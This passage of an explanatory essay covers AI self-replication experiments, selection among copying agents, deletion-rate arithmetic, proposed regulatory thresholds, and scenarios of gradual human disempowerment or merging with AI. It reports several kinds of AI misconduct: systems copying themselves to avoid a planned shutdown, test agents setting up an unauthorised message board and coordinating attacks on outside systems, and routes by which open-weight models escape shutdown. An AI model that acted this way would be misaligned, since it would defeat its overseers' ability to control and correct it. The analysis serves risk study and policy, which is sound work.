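In all of these cases, a company or a research team made the copies or wrote the program that did. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 systems ten attempts each to create a working copy on another machine they could reach. Eleven succeeded at least once. Larger models tended to succeed more often, from 10 percent of attempts for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

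Pan and colleagues mainly used open-weight models. An agent that runs on a closed model can copy its own program but not the model, so the copy stops working if the developer turns off the server. Publishing weights therefore removes a simple way to stop an escaped system.

These experiments met the heredity condition, since each copy could do what the original did. But like most computer viruses, the copies were not meant to vary, and they did not compete with one another over many generations. The researchers reset the test environment before each attempt. The systems usually copied themselves because someone had told them to. More worryingly, some systems in a separate set of trials copied themselves without explicit instructions after discovering that people planned to shut them down, though this still isn't evolution.

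The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, separately tests the skills that AI systems need to copy themselves: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model elsewhere and keeping it running. The models of the time, which are now old, could do many parts of these tasks, but the institute did not consider them a credible threat. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites a May 2026 paper which reports that language models can break into computers and copy themselves without human help.

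In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they began sharing discoveries on a message board they had created without permission, which they also used to coordinate attacks on outside systems. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

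OpenAI had already started these agents, so they were not the offspring of other agents. But information spread among them, because an agent could post a discovery and others could use or adapt it. Useful posts may have attracted more imitators than useless ones. If so, the agents' methods briefly met all three conditions, even though the agents did not. This resembles human culture, in which a recipe can spread through a village without anyone having a child. The process ended when OpenAI contained the agents, so there is no evidence of what longer selection would have produced.

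### How much removal is enough

For AI to evolve outside human control, copies would have to keep spreading while people tried to delete them. Suppose one system in 10,000 has a heritable trait that gives it the same advantage as the dishonest agents in the Price equation example, 12 copies for every 10 of its rivals. In each generation, people find and delete a fraction *d* of the systems with the trait. Compared with the rest of the population, their numbers then change by this factor in each generation:

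1.2 × (1 − *d*)

The trait spreads if this is greater than 1, so people must again remove more than one sixth of its carriers, or about 17 percent, in every generation. Deleting slightly fewer only slows it down:

| Share deleted per generation | Growth factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | Reaches half the population in about 50 generations |
| 10 percent | 1.08 | Reaches half in about 120 generations |
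| 15 percent | 1.02 | Reaches half in about 465 generations |
| 20 percent | 0.96 | Becomes half as common about every 17 generations |

In the second row, the trait takes about 60 generations to reach 1 percent of the population, then about 60 more to reach half. During the first 60 generations, a random sample of 50 systems would probably include none with the trait. If a generation lasts a day, people have about four months before the trait reaches half the population. If a generation is a new commercial model every six months, they have about 60 years.

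Nobody has measured either number for real AI systems. An average deletion rate can also mislead. Suppose half of the copies run on rented servers, where people delete 30 percent per generation, and half on private computers, where they delete only 5 percent. The average, 17.5 percent, would stop the trait from spreading if it applied everywhere, but on the private computers the growth factor is 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, so the trait continues to spread there. On a company's own servers, the rate can be close to 100 percent, because the company can turn everything off.

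The calculation also assumes that each system succeeds or fails independently of the others. Crawley and Tanaka drop this assumption in a model of agents that take over computers and use them to run more agents. The group grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. Suppose it loses 20 percent of its members in each period, and a successful attempt to gain computers doubles it before losses. If the chance of success doesn't depend on the group's size, the group grows only when that chance is above 20 percent.

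Agents that work together may succeed more often as their numbers rise. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 has a 10 percent chance of success, so it shrinks. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent, but that is enough for a group of more than about 463 to grow. This is an Allee effect, a disadvantage of small populations that may also have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. Here it helps people until the group of agents is large enough to grow.

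Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any real group of agents is close to the threshold. They assume that the agents never run out of computers to take over and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. The second assumption seems doubtful, since 700 agents attacking a company attract more attention than 16. A higher rate of loss would raise the threshold or remove it. They also criticize current testing because tests of small groups can't show that a much larger one is safe, and this criticism doesn't depend on those details. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents.

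### Thresholds for regulators

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage" as well as how capable it is. They propose that an assessment cover at least five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with another model
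- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales, users' attention or success at evading control
- what it can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers and robots

The first four criteria closely match the conditions for evolution, and the fifth affects how much harm the system could do. The Darwin Gödel Machine would score high on persistence and variation, but its agents had limited access to anything outside the experiment. A chatbot that can't modify itself would score low on variation, even if users' approval affects how its developer trains the next version. The score would therefore miss part of the GPT-4o case unless regulators assessed the company's whole process of updating the model.

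Rana and Singh also propose that AI systems should not be able to acquire cloud computers by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. They say developers of high-impact agents should record the ancestry of each version, including its instructions, memories and any merged models, and test in advance whether they can shut it down. Each variant should also carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke.

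Most of these are rules that a system either meets or breaks. They are easier to check than a numerical threshold, but regulators can't use them to determine how much copying or variation is too much. That would require developers to estimate how fast unauthorized copies could spread, what share of them people would find, and how both change with the number of agents. Controlled experiments could provide some of these figures.

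The rules would also work much better for closed models than for open-weight ones. Revoking a signature stops a model only on computers that check for it, and someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer can leave out the check.

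## Long-run displacement: lasting control, dependence and merging

Any rules for copying and changing AI will have to keep working for as long as people and AI coexist. The fact that people made the first AI systems is permanent, but it does not protect anyone by itself. People are safe for now because they choose what AI systems are like, decide how many copies run, and supply the power and chips. They could lose this control in a struggle or give it up voluntarily.

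### Whether the danger falls over time

Suppose that each year people have a 0.1 percent chance of losing control of AI for good. Their chance of still having control after *n* years is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which is about 90 percent after a century, 37 percent after 1,000 years, and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 years.

Now suppose the chance of losing control is 1 percent over the first decade and halves in every later decade. The chances (1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on) never add up to more than 2 percent, so people have about a 98 percent chance of never losing control. The first decade is almost equally dangerous in both cases, so getting through it safely would tell us very little about which case we were in.

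The danger also has to fall fast enough for control to last forever. If it is 1 percent in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, people have a 95 percent chance of keeping control for 1,000 years and an 89 percent chance of keeping it for a million. But they will lose it eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

If the constant case and the halving case are equally likely, the chance of keeping control for 10,000 years is about 49 percent, almost all of it from the halving case. Over such long periods, whether the danger keeps falling matters much more than how high it is today. These numbers are invented, and they include only irreversible losses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wouldn't count, because OpenAI contained them.

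Boudry compares feral AI to computer viruses, which defenders have learned to block long before every computer in the world was infected. He thinks that with docile AIs on our side, a feral AI could end humanity only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. This is a good reason to think that most attacks will fail, but a contest that neither side wins for good is more like the constant case than the halving one. Boudry notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

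A better reason to expect the danger to fall is that software can preserve its goals. Like Omohundro's book-loving agent, an AI whose goal was to keep people in charge would have reason to protect that goal and to check that its successors shared it. It could also compare each successor with an exact copy of the original, which no animal breeder could do. This tendency to preserve goals could keep a well-made AI dependable for a very long time, although it also makes a badly made one hard to correct.

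This depends on developers getting the goal right before they lose the ability to correct it, and on each generation of AI passing it on very reliably. If each generation has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to pass it on, the goal has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 generations. That many generations would take 500 years with a new one every six months, but about 19 years if AI systems designed and released their own successors every week. AI already leads a growing share of the research at Anthropic, so generations could become much shorter.

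The AIs that protect us would also be under selection. An AI that must ask permission before it shuts down a suspicious program is slower than one with the authority to act at once, so a company under attack has a reason to choose the second. After many such choices, the defenders could be more capable than the feral AIs and harder for people to overrule. Docile AIs might well defeat every feral one and still leave people dependent on those AIs staying docile.

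### People as the domesticated party

Samuel Butler expected people to give up control without a fight. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed in June 1863, predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off. Butler argued that people treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines would treat people kindly for the same reason, since they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones.

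Butler saw that this protection might not last, because machines would need people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and people were eager to bring that about. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. Butler was at least half joking, but he returned to the subject in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has abolished most of its machines. A passage in the novel condemns people who accept so "dishonourable" a future because they expect to be comfortable in it, which is the argument his own letter had made for accepting it.

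Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* makes a modern version of Butler's case and considers human domestication much more likely than extinction. An AI clever enough to seek its own survival would know that it needed people to pay for its servers and stop squirrels from chewing through its cables. It would do better to reward the people who helped it, and many of them would defend it as long as the harm fell on others. The article compares AI to urban freeways, which destroyed neighbourhoods but are now hard to remove because so many people use them.

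People can depend on something without being ruled by it, as a city depends on its sewers. Dependence becomes displacement when an AI or its owners can withhold what people need, or decide the terms on which people get it.

Farm animals show that depending on a weaker species gives the stronger one a reason to keep it in existence, but not to treat it well. Livestock make up roughly 60 percent of the world's mammals by mass, people about 36 percent and wild mammals about 4 percent. Cattle and pigs are so numerous because they are useful to a more intelligent species. But many of them spend their lives in crowded sheds, and people decide when they breed and die. Butler was therefore wrong that dependence on a species guarantees kindness towards it.

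That reason can disappear quickly, as it did for horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Tractors, trucks and cars took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The population fell because owners stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, not because engines harmed horses or competed with them for food. The number of horses has since recovered somewhat, largely because people enjoy riding them.

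Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in demand for their work wouldn't by itself make them disappear. They also own property and vote, which gives them some say in what happens after they stop being useful. If they lose that say, the comparison with horses becomes much closer.

Being liked may protect a species better than being useful. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) observes that dogs led humans to become fond of them, and now receive toys, clothes and advanced surgery from a far more intelligent species. Dogs could do this because humans were already capable of affection, probably as a result of caring for children. An AI would have no such feelings unless its training produced them. Being human-made could help here, because developers can try to build in concern for people, whereas dogs and humans evolved to suit each other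 without anyone planning it.

The economics writer Noah Smith is less hopeful about living with a stronger partner. When his pet rabbit accidentally bit him, he needed only a bandage, but a tiger would have killed him. Smith (2026) argues in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that we keep pets weaker than ourselves so that we can restrain them, and that from now on we will be "sleeping next to a tiger". According to Boudry, Smith has also suggested that we may end up as AI's pets. Boudry disagrees, and argues in general that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Even if he is right and an AI need not have a tiger's motives, Smith's point about restraint still holds, because people who can't overpower a partner have to rely on its motives being good.

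A future in which people live as pets would count as displacement, even if the AIs were kind. Pet dogs get excellent medical care, but their owners decide whether to have them neutered. Similarly, many people might be healthier and more comfortable than they are now, but humanity as a whole would have lost its influence.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their influence without being owned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. People also steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' need for human work and thought may matter more, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

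Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of its output has gone to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because their employers pay them, and farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because people can pay. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

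Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator can't treat soldiers too badly, and they sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil. Rentier states tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But rentier states still need human soldiers and police, while a government with AI security forces might not.

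Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes gave moody, hostile replies and called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the character entered the training text of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

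Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on one of these institutions to correct another can simply move the problem. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too.

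Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and more and more economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. They compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which can't understand or influence the system that feeds them.

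Norway is an encouraging exception among oil states. It was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that elections and courts can survive when a government gets a lot of money from sources other than ordinary taxpayers, provided that they are strong beforehand. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and staffs its offices and army with them, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither their taxes nor their work.

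Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. In the same way, Jedlička argues, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

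This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organize, but they expect resistance to become harder as AI gives governments and companies more power. A strike works while an employer still needs the strikers, and a protest is more likely to succeed while a government needs police officers who may sympathize with it. If people become alarmed early, they could therefore prevent a decline that they couldn't stop later. But people won't necessarily mobilize against AI. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, thousands of users demanded it back, and Jedlička also lists attachment among the forces that could redirect events.

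In gradual disempowerment, workers would lose influence first, then citizens whose governments no longer needed them. The owners of AI companies would gain at both stages, and if they stayed in charge, most people would have been displaced by other people. This would become an AI takeover only if the owners also lost control, perhaps because they had handed so many decisions to AI that they could no longer understand or reverse them.

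### Joining with AI

Barnett thinks a violent takeover is unlikely, but he doesn't assume that our species will survive in its present form for the next billion years. In his reply to Grunewald, he suggested that merging with AIs may be our best hope of surviving in the long run, as merging with modern humans perhaps was for the Neanderthals.

The Neanderthals are not a very encouraging precedent for merging with AI. Some of their DNA survives in living people, but the Neanderthals themselves disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Absorption can displace a population even if some of its members benefit. Language models already have a comparable inheritance because they learned from human writing, so something human would survive in them even if humans died out.

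In "The Merge", a 2017 blog post about conflict between two species, Sam Altman wrote that merging with AI is probably our best outcome. He thought this could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. If people kept their values and still made most of the decisions, merging would be more like gaining a new ability than being displaced. People who couldn't afford to merge, or refused to, might still be displaced by those who did.

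Competition could also make such a union unstable. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a strong chess player working with a program could beat the program alone. Programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little and can easily make the team worse. A company that pairs people with AI will have a reason to drop the people once they slow the AI down, unless customers or the law require the company to keep them.

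In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks what it would take for people and AI to become so closely joined that they evolved as a single unit. Something similar has happened several times before. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe that once lived separately, and now neither part can reproduce alone. In Rainey's terms, the combination became a new evolutionary individual, meeting Lewontin's conditions as a unit.

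A rule imposed from outside can start this process. Rainey describes an experiment with two versions of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other glowing green and growing faster. The researchers put a mixture in each of 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose at random which to keep, the green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the most evenly mixed wells, both versions survived. The two versions could not reproduce together, but the researchers' rule made each one's success depend on being mixed with the other.

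Rainey imagines a similar rule for people. A law would require everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and an AI shaped by their parents' lives. If some pairs left more descendants than others, selection would act on the pairs, and he expects people and AI to become increasingly dependent on each other. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey compares this with two other routes:

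| | Does the AI reproduce? | What could join it to people |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure, such as today's language models | No, but developers keep updating it | Institutions that let people have children only in connection with a particular AI |
| Independent AI lineages | Yes, by itself | Each side doing better with the other, and ways to punish cheating |
| Inherited AI | Yes, when parents pass on a copy | A rule that children receive their parents' AI |

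Rainey thinks the first route is not enough for a full transition because the human–AI pair never reproduces as a unit. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes these conditions as a way to recognize such a transition if it happens.

In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". The law and the devices may be possible soon, but thirty-five human generations would take about 900 years. Families would probably replace their AIs many times within each generation. If everyone switched to the same new model, a child's AI would be no more like the parents' AI than like any other family's, and selection would have much less to act on. Only the stored memories and settings might still differ between families.

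Businesses could change much faster. Rainey (2026) suggests that a company might encode its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. The new business would inherit its character from the old one. Competition could then favour combinations of AI and people that spread well, and the businesses would keep the people who followed the AI's instructions. Restaurant chains similarly open branches from a manual, but an AI system could also give orders and revise itself.

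Neither route guarantees that people would be in charge. The descendants of one of the two ancient microbes lost most of their genes and became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, while the other microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg compared this merger to one between humans and AI in a 2025 article, which the Santa Fe Institute summarized in *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). People might likewise become essential but subordinate. Rainey argues that AI's human origin "would confer no protection", because selection would favour whichever arrangement spread best, regardless of where its parts came from.

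He also gives the example of Tasmanian devils, which suffer from a contagious cancer that descends from the cells of a single devil and now evolves as a separate lineage. Coming from a devil has not made the cancer harmless to devils. But the devils had no say in how it developed, whereas people would write the rules that joined them to AI. AI's human origin could therefore matter a great deal at the start, even if Rainey is right that it would stop mattering later.

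Mitochondria are a great evolutionary success, since nearly all animal and plant cells contain them. As far as anyone knows, they don't experience being subordinate, but people in their position would. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI combination could become an evolutionary individual without becoming a single mind. The people in it might still have their own wishes but little power to act on them. In that case, they would have been displaced within the combination, even if it did well as a whole.
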